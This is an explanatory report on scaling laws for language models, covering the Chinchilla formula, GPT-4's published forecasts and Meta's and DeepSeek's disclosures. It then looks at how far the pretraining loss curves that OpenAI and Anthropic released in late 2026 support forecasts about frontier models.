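# Unpublished scaling results at frontier AI developers, and what public scaling research can still predict

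## What is a scaling law, and what does a developer use it for?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it, measured by the model's size, the amount of data, or the number of arithmetic operations. For language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to forecast the performance of a much larger model. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, plan their largest training runs this way but publish little of the work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes, "Labs rarely share this kind of data." Researchers elsewhere fit their own scaling laws, mainly to small models whose weights and training details are public. This report examines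 how well those public laws can support forecasts about frontier models.

### Tokens, pretraining and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably.

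Reinforcement learning then builds on that base. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest assistants.

Developers measure a model's performance in pretraining by its loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero. The average over a long text is called the cross-entropy, or simply the loss, and lower is better. Some developers instead use perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number. Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, show both formulas. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to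 a perplexity of about 7, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

Developers measure loss on a held-out set, text that they keep out of training so that the model cannot score well by memorising it. Loss depends heavily on the choice of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 2026, reports losses below 1 on the company's internal codebase, which cannot sensibly be compared with a loss of 1.94 on general text. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Bits per byte avoids this problem by measuring loss per byte of text instead. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 1.94 per token becomes about 0.70 bits per byte.

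### The Chinchilla formula

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute must decide whether to use it on a bigger model or on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, addresses this choice, and its answer is usually named after Chinchilla, the model trained to test it. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction.

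They modelled the loss at the end of pretraining as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added because a model with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. The third is the loss added because the model has trained for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each one shrinks as N or D grows.

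The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (A later replication found errors in this fit, but the constants still serve to show how the formula works.) Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. For the data, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 divided by that is 0.163. The predicted loss is then

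1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of this loss is irreducible. Only about 0.25 can be reduced, and it falls slowly as compute grows. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, trained with a hundred times the compute, would still have a predicted loss of 1.81, which halves the reducible part. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the usual picture, a power law that appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When the formula includes an irreducible term, E, the line is straight only after subtracting E, which is inferred from the shape of the curve rather than observed directly. OpenAI lists the "unknown floor" among the drawbacks of its own loss metric.

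The formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. If 6ND is fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, and calculus gives the N at which the loss is lowest. The best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), and the best amount of data as compute to the power α/(α+β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated these exponents at 0.46 and 0.54 from this formula, and at almost exactly one half each from two other methods, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute only to the extent that α and β differ. Since they are close, the ratio hardly changes. In practice, the rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

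DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used about the same compute. Many developers now train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ratio of 20 minimises only the training loss for a given training budget, and that a developer who expects to serve a model to many users may prefer a smaller one trained on far more text, because it is cheaper to run.

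### From small runs to a large one

The Chinchilla work shows the routine that developers follow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one series, they fixed nine compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10^21 FLOP, trained models of different sizes at each budget, and found the size with the lowest loss. They then extended the trend through those nine best sizes to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 190 times the compute of the largest run in the series. This multiple is referred to below as the extrapolation ratio.

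"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated that the best model size was 40 to 70 billion parameters, and tested this with Chinchilla, a model at the top of that range. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%. This was good evidence that the scaling law had led to a better model size. It was weaker evidence that the law was accurate at large scale because, as the paper acknowledges, there were only two comparable large runs and no tests at intermediate scales.

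Developers use scaling laws because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they cannot find the right settings by trial and error at full size. Wolfe explains in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that they instead train smaller models under various settings, fit a law to the results, and extrapolate to the large run. He reports that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Such forecasts also help teams raise money. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), says they let teams propose training projects costing many millions of dollars "with reasonable confidence" of a valuable result.

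Developers also use the small runs to make choices other than size. A developer can train a series of small models with a new data mixture or architecture and see whether the whole curve moves down before committing to the change. If the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, the efficiency gain is a factor of two. The small runs provide some evidence of whether that gain will hold at a thousand times the scale, but they can't prove it.

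Once the large run has started, developers use the forecast to check its progress. They measure loss throughout training, and a run that drifts above its expected path may have a fault in the data or the training software that the team would want to catch early. Developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) as a run proceeds, so a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point. They therefore need to compare a half-finished large run with half-finished small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues partly blame the effect of the schedule for the advice in an influential 2020 scaling paper led by Jared Kaplan, which recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Much of the field followed that advice for two years.

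### The results that stay private

A developer that works in this way builds up a store of results, most of which never need to leave the company:

- The fitted constants, meaning E, A, B and the exponents for the developer's own data and architecture. With these, an outsider who knew the size and data of a planned model could calculate its expected loss.
- The raw runs behind the fit: the parameters, tokens, compute and final loss of every small model. Constants are hard to check without them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of the field, warn that the choice of equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law. To re-examine the Chinchilla constants, the replication team behind *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) first had to reconstruct part of the original dataset.
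- Predicted and actual losses for the large runs, ideally with the date of each prediction and its extrapolation ratio.
- Measured efficiency gains from new methods and new data, with the scale at which the developer measured them.
- Reinforcement-learning curves, which plot a model's score against the compute spent on that stage. Pretraining loss does not register reinforcement learning at all, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training.
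- Failed runs, including those that became unstable, missed their forecast, or tried an idea that worked in small models and then stopped working. A record of successes alone makes the method look more reliable than it is.

The easiest thing for a developer to release is the final loss of a finished model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, plots 13 such losses from OpenAI against the models' release dates. Data of this kind can show how fast loss is falling but not whether the developer predicted the fall, which would be more useful to know for forecasting the next model.

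Models trained in different ways can reach the same loss. Under the Chinchilla constants, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla, 1.94. A third model could reach that loss with less compute than either if it had better data or a better training method. An outsider who knows only the loss cannot tell these cases apart, though each has different implications for what the developer could reach with ten times the compute.

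Comparing a scaling law's prediction with the result of a later run tests the law. Fitting a curve to finished runs is a much weaker test, because a formula with five adjustable constants can describe old data well and still extrapolate badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but that when it is fitted to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. The paper proposes judging any loss law by how well it predicts larger runs from smaller ones. Frontier developers are in the best position to apply that test at the largest scale, because they pay for the runs.

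The size of a prediction error is also informative. Suppose that a developer predicts a loss of 1.94 and gets 1.91. The difference is under 2% of the total loss but about 12% of the reducible part, and on the Chinchilla constants a developer who scaled parameters and tokens together would need about 2.4 times the compute to achieve it. Either the large run benefited from an efficiency gain that did not appear in the small runs, or the fitted law was wrong by the same amount. One pair of numbers is not enough to tell which. Several pairs, at known extrapolation ratios, would at least give a typical error, which an outsider could apply to the developer's next forecast without seeing the constants. The predictions have to predate the results, because a developer who fits the curve afterwards can nearly always make it pass through the final point.

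## What did frontier developers publish about scaling, and when did they stop?

OpenAI and DeepMind published scaling laws in 2020 and 2022 with their fitted constants and enough detail for outsiders to use them. OpenAI stopped doing so in March 2023, when it described two successful forecasts of GPT-4's performance but withheld the model's size, training data and compute. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek still published fuller accounts in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic released some of their pretraining losses in late 2026.

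### The papers of 2020 and 2022

Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the first of these papers with a team at OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted separate power laws for model size, data and compute. The compute law was

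L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute of a model of the best size, in petaflop/s-days (one of these is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The formula has no term for irreducible loss. The team acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten before the loss reached zero, but saw no sign of flattening in their own runs.

Outsiders could use these constants to estimate the loss of OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its training compute was about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The formula then gives a loss of about 1.76 on the paper's test text. This estimate is rough because GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the same calculation for GPT-4 three years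 later.

The 2020 paper also described the training text (20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to), the optimiser, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule. These details allowed Hoffmann and colleagues to trace part of their disagreement with the paper to its learning-rate schedule, and to note that many of its models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

DeepMind was similarly open about its method. The Chinchilla paper gives the equation, the constants and the fitting procedure, which uses a penalty that limits the influence of outlying runs. To show how stable the exponents were, the team refitted them on 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the data. For the first of its three methods, the exponent for model size mostly fell between 0.488 and 0.502. But the paper shows the individual runs only as points and curves on charts, so the later replication team had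 to reconstruct part of the data.

The same paper has a table of parameters and training tokens for the largest models of the day, including Google's LaMDA (137 billion parameters, 168 billion tokens), GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher. An outsider in early 2022 could therefore estimate the training compute of several leading models with one multiplication each.

### GPT-4: two forecasts without the inputs

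OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the turning point because it gives better evidence of forecasting skill than either earlier paper but much less of the information others would need to repeat the forecasting.

The first forecast was of GPT-4's final pretraining loss on a held-out set of code from OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods and fitted

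L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss. The largest of these models used about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results from it, and GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve. OpenAI described the accuracy as high but gave no numerical error.

This is an extrapolation ratio of about 10,000, compared with about 190 for the Chinchilla team's estimate of the best model size, and OpenAI made the prediction before it had the result. The prediction is strong evidence that OpenAI could forecast that model's loss, but weaker evidence about how reliable such forecasts are in general, because it covers one model and one dataset, and OpenAI chose to publish it after it had succeeded.

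OpenAI printed the equation without values for a, b and c. It also rescaled the compute axis of its chart so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Write C₄ for GPT-4's compute and x for another model's compute as a fraction of it. Then C = xC₄, and the law becomes

L = (aC₄^b)x^b + c

The exponent b and the floor c are unchanged, so an outsider could estimate both by reading points off the chart and fitting a curve, at least for OpenAI's code and methods at the time. But the chart gives a and C₄ only in combination, so an outsider who doesn't know C₄ cannot work out what loss a given number of FLOP would produce.

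The second forecast was of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. A model attempts each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that, across a group of problems, the average of the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls roughly as a power law:

−average[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts contributes 6.9 to this average, one that it solves half the time contributes 0.69, and one that it always solves contributes nothing. The logarithm makes early progress visible. If a small model improves from one success in a thousand to one in a hundred on a problem, its success rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the problem's contribution to the average drops from 6.9 to 4.6.

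For this forecast, OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The report shows the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

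The method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI could therefore forecast improvement on problems that small models occasionally solve, but not the point at which a large model begins to solve problems that small ones never do, even though those problems matter more to anyone worried about new capabilities.

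OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find cases where larger models do worse. Performance on the task had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a straightforward extrapolation from smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Other researchers have since reused the pass-rate idea, but had to estimate the constants themselves. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar formula, with an added term for irreducible error, to the chance that a model solves a problem within k attempts. The fitted exponent rises from about 0.12 to 0.38 as k increases, so even if OpenAI had published its constants, they would have applied only to its own testing procedure.

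OpenAI left almost everything else out of the report, including the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It gave as its reasons "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report also contains no reinforcement-learning curves, though outsiders needed them less in 2023 than they would now. OpenAI found that the base model and the version with later training did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in its exams, so outsiders could learn much of what mattered for that kind of test from a forecast of the base model.

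OpenAI planned to give more technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It also planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training its large models, and hoped that other developers would do the same. The losses it released in November 2026 came without predictions to compare them with.

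### Fuller accounts from Meta and DeepSeek

Some developers kept publishing training details after GPT-4. In July 2024, Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), which reports that its largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The paper also lists the number of layers, the learning rates and the data mix, which was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta also released the model's weights.

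To choose the model's size, Meta followed the Chinchilla routine, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. It fitted a power law to the number of training tokens used by the best model at each budget:

best number of tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53

Extended to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, an extrapolation ratio of 3,800, Meta's fit recommended a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

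The printed constants do not reproduce this recommendation. They give about 10.5 trillion tokens, which at the same compute implies a model of roughly 600 billion parameters. The gap is probably due to rounding, since an exponent of 0.538 instead of 0.53 gives almost exactly Meta's figure. When the formula is extrapolated this far beyond the data, raising the exponent by less than 0.01 raises the recommended number of tokens by more than half. The error may matter little in practice, because Meta found that small departures from the best model size affect the loss less as compute grows. But an outsider who extrapolates a published law this far still needs either more decimal places or the results of the training runs.

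Meta's formula gives the best number of tokens, and from that the best model size, but not the expected loss. Meta forecast the large model's benchmark scores separately, using a two-step procedure.

The paper reports a technique that helped a small model but not a large one, a kind of result that developers seldom publish. Near the end of training, Meta lowered the learning rate to zero while feeding the model extra high-quality data, a step known as annealing. When that data included the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on them by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, but the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible. Meta suggested that the larger model already reasoned well enough not to need the specific practice. A team that had tested the technique only at 8 billion parameters would have greatly overestimated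 how much it would help the larger model.

Other results stayed private. Meta compared data mixes in small runs, but the paper gives the chosen mix without the curves for the rejected ones. Those curves would have shown how much a better mix improved performance and whether the mixes ranked the same at larger scale.

*DeepSeek LLM* (2024), DeepSeek's paper on its first general language model, also has a substantial scaling section. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (Naveed, Khan and colleagues, 2023, updated 2024), DeepSeek ran experiments at eight compute budgets and published formulas for the best batch size, learning rate, model size and amount of data. The batch size and learning rate formulas are useful additions because a small lab that copies only the recommended model size can still get a poor result, and a misleading scaling curve, if it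 sets the learning rate badly.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, even basic facts about a closed model could reach the public through private correspondence. In a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, a writer said Anthropic had contacted him to correct an article. The company told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The 10^26 figure was a reporting threshold in a US executive order that President Trump had revoked in January 2025. The correction gave outsiders only an upper limit on compute, whereas Meta had given a figure.

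The lack of data affected policy research too. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulation based on training compute might be losing its justification because pretraining was yielding less than before. He had to rely on press reports for the claim that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large runs, and he noted that others disputed it. The developers' own loss curves would have been much better evidence. When OpenAI published its losses nearly two years later, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release "great and rare transparency" and the first information from a closed lab to support the view that pretraining was not plateauing.

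Anthropic has openly withheld details of one efficiency gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the company's Mythos Preview model, quotes a passage that appears to come from Anthropic's documentation. According to the passage, part of the model's improvement came from research advances made without significant help from AI, but Anthropic cannot substantiate this publicly because the details are "research-sensitive". External reviewers received more detail, but the public learns neither the size of the gain nor the scale at which Anthropic measured it.

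OpenAI's November 2026 release was unusual. The Hindustan Times reported that no comparable figures were available from other labs. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. The table gives the latest scaling disclosure discussed here from each of four developers. It doesn't cover all their system cards and model reports from 2025 and 2026, so Google and Meta may have published more since the older dates shown for them. xAI has no row, but it may also have published scaling results.

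| Developer | Document | Scaling results in it | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's post, November 2026 | Pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, on internal code | Model sizes, training tokens, compute, fitted constants, earlier predictions |
| Anthropic | Kaplan's article, December 2026 | Pretraining loss of its models over time | Details of the research advance behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld separately |
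| Google (DeepMind) | Hoffmann and colleagues, March 2022 | Fitted constants, fitting method, charts of over 400 runs, size and tokens of the final model | A table of the individual runs |
| Meta | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, July 2024 | Size, tokens and compute of the final model, a fit for the best number of tokens, a benchmark forecast | A fitted formula for loss, curves for rejected data mixes |

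In the two older papers, Google and Meta explained how they planned a model and gave enough numbers for others to attempt the same calculation. In the two recent releases, OpenAI and Anthropic reported how well their models performed but disclosed little about what went into them. A later section examines some plots OpenAI has published on reinforcement learning for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

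### The reasons developers give

The GPT-4 report gives both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said competition was the main reason in an interview for Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. He said "it is simply a competitive environment" and that OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He presented safety mainly as a reason for the future, when models would be capable enough to do serious harm and developers would need to limit information about how they had made them.

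In 2026, OpenAI gave safety as a reason to publish. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's post that releasing the losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Kaplan likewise presented Anthropic's release as a contribution to shared measures for pacing AI development. Publishing losses for safety reasons is compatible with Sutskever's argument, which was about methods, because a list of losses does not tell anyone how to build a model.

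Pachocki's remark is also some of the best available evidence that the figures have commercial value, because he was explaining a decision to publish and had no need to justify secrecy. Other evidence is weaker. The Hindustan Times described pretraining metrics as closely guarded trade secrets, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI had published "at a real cost to itself", but neither estimated the cost.

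The value of a scaling result to a rival probably varies a great deal by type. Fitted constants may be worth little to a large rival. Meta's biggest fitting run used less than a three-thousandth of the compute of its final model, so another well-funded developer could run similar experiments. It would have to run them anyway, because some of the constants depend on the tokenizer and vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Methods that improve efficiency are more valuable, since a rival could apply them directly to its next model. Final losses fall somewhere in between, because a rival could learn from them how far ahead or behind it is, and perhaps that a better method exists, but not what the method is.

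## What do the loss curves released in late 2026 show?

OpenAI's curve shows the loss of its base models barely changing between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then falling quickly in 2026. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. Both companies plotted loss against date rather than compute, so outsiders can see how fast pretraining has improved but not how much of the improvement came from using more compute.

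### OpenAI's thirteen models

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor. This is literally true, because a compression program can use a language model's predictions to give likely tokens shorter codes. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a model with lower loss produces a smaller file. Pachocki argues that lowering this loss is the main source of surprising new abilities in OpenAI's models. In his view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

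His chart shows the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. He chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most when judging its own pretraining. He acknowledges that loss on code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given the text they were trained on.

The text of the post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that Pachocki does not name. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and he writes that the unnamed model "started producing groundbreaking results". The other models appear only as points on the chart. Mowshowitz compares several of them and also quotes a statement by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that adds a Microsoft model.

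| Base model | Loss per token | Typical probability of the right token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% | Mowshowitz, from the chart |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | Suleyman, in Mowshowitz |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | close to MAI-2 Base | about 44% | Suleyman, in Mowshowitz |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | OpenAI |

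The third column is e raised to the power of minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. Its rise from 37% to 47% over four years understates the improvement on hard tokens, because code is full of tokens that any competent model predicts almost perfectly, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. If 20% of tokens account for almost all of the loss, the typical probability of the right token among them rises from 0.7% to 2.2%, a factor of three.

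GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is an exception to the long plateau. Mowshowitz notes that it scores about as well as GPT-5.5, and he attributes its low loss to its size. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main line of models back to a level the company had already reached with a larger model. Apart from GPT-4.5, he concludes, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

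### Microsoft's figure and Anthropic's curve

Microsoft measured MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission. Suleyman said the two companies' models use the same tokenizer, which makes the 0.819 directly comparable with OpenAI's figures. He placed MAI-2 Base "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Microsoft, because OpenAI's internal code probably resembles OpenAI's training data more than Microsoft's, and a model predicts familiar styles of code better.

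Few other developers could repeat the exercise. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the dataset a special case, and said that comparisons across the industry would need other evaluation sets and perhaps a switch to bits per byte.

Anthropic's curve came out on 4 December. Mowshowitz had urged the company to publish one but thought securities rules might delay it until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market flotation ended. Kaplan plots Anthropic's pretraining loss against time beside a matching chart for OpenAI, and both curves fall. He also discusses trends in the ECI, an index that combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Unlike loss, the ECI reflects the effects of reinforcement learning.

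Anthropic's chart therefore has the same kind of horizontal axis as OpenAI's. It shows loss falling at a second developer, which is some evidence that the decline is not peculiar to OpenAI's code or models. But outsiders cannot tell which company is ahead by comparing the two curves. That would require both companies to measure loss on the same text and allow for their tokenizers.

### How equal compression can give different losses

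Suppose two models compress the same 1,000 bytes of code to the same number of bits, but model A's tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and model B's averages 5. Model A has 250 tokens to predict and model B has only 200, so model B uses more bits per token.

The conversion from loss per token to bits per byte takes two divisions. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, turns the loss into bits, and dividing by the average length of a token spreads those bits over its bytes:

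bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens in 1,000 bytes | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Bits for the whole text | 289 | 289 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

The two models are equally good compressors, yet their losses differ by 0.20, more than the gap between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 on OpenAI's chart. Loss per token can even rank the worse compressor first. If model B's loss improved to 0.95, it would use only 0.274 bits per byte and be the better compressor by 5%, but its loss per token would still be much worse than model A's.

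Bits per byte removes only the effect of the tokenizer. A company that measured its models on tidy, repetitive code would still report a lower figure than one that used research notebooks. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) regard this as a minor obstacle because a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset and test every company's models on it.

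### METR's two lines

In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's data with two straight segments that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until that breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model that also appears on the chart.

A fall of 0.156 a year is large on this scale, enough to take a model from GPT-4's level to 0.76 in just under a year. In Microsoft's case, the difference between 0.819 and 0.76 is roughly four and a half months of progress at that pace.

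The first segment fits the early data poorly. Its slope of 0.022 a year implies that loss fell by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but loss fell by 0.08 in just the few months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Loss then hardly moved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5, and the line averages the early drop with this flat period. The ratio of seven is sensitive to small changes in the first slope because that slope is its denominator and is so small. If the first slope had been 0.035, the ratio would be about 4.5, even with the same 2026 data.

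There is also less data than the number of models suggests. A developer can build several releases on one base model, and outsiders suspected OpenAI of doing roughly that. The 2025 essay *My AGI timeline updates from GPT 5 and 2025 so far* judged that GPT-5 probably did not rest on a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors, a guess that fits the flat stretch OpenAI has now published. If several points on that stretch come from the same pretraining run, they don't provide independent evidence about the trend. The month of the breakpoint also deserves little weight. The two fitted lines can meet between data points, so a break in February doesn't mean that a model with a much lower loss appeared that month.

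None of this removes the bend. A fall of roughly 0.15 within a year, after years near 0.9, would be visible on the chart without a fitted line. Under a fixed scaling law, if a developer increases compute by the same factor every year and changes nothing else, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. OpenAI's curve instead stayed nearly flat and then fell steeply. Either the company's compute grew faster than before, its methods and data improved faster, or the measurement changed.

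### What could have bent the curve

In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments", and to a lesser extent to automation. He is better placed to know than anyone outside the company, but he doesn't separate research from compute, and the two have quite different implications for what comes next.

More specifically, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for about two years, fixed the trouble, and then released the accumulated improvements together. As the main evidence, gw reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud (the codename of a model from around March 2026) as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Press coverage supports the outline of this account. In Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*,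 Brockman calls Spud "a new pre-train", and The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) relayed a report in late March that Spud had finished pretraining.

The timing is also consistent with this explanation. gw guesses that the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in mathematics was GPT-6.2 Astra or a sibling built on the same base, which would put five or six months between it and Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that a top-scale training run takes three to four months, so that leaves enough time to fix the problems, apply the saved-up research and train a larger model. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

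This seems the best available explanation for when the fall began, because it also accounts for the plateau. However, Brockman was promoting a product, and "two years of research" is not a measurement. OpenAI also reached a lower loss in early 2025 by training a larger model, GPT-4.5, so the plateau may partly reflect a preference for models that were cheap to serve. Finally, Mowshowitz says the renewed improvement began with GPT-5.3, while Spud was apparently still unreleased in April. If GPT-5.3 came out before Spud, some of the improvement began before the big new base model arrived.

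The backlog account and a lasting acceleration lead to different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is 0.06 to 0.08 below the mathematics model's 0.76. If loss keeps falling at METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year, that will take five or six months. If the drop in loss in 2026 came mostly from delayed work, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide. Assuming the mathematics model dates from around September 2026, as gw's account implies, loss has fallen by about 0.04 a year since GPT-4, or 0.06 a year since GPT-3.5. At those rates, the same reduction would take between one and two years. Results from two or three more OpenAI base models on the same dataset would help considerably to distinguish between the two explanations.

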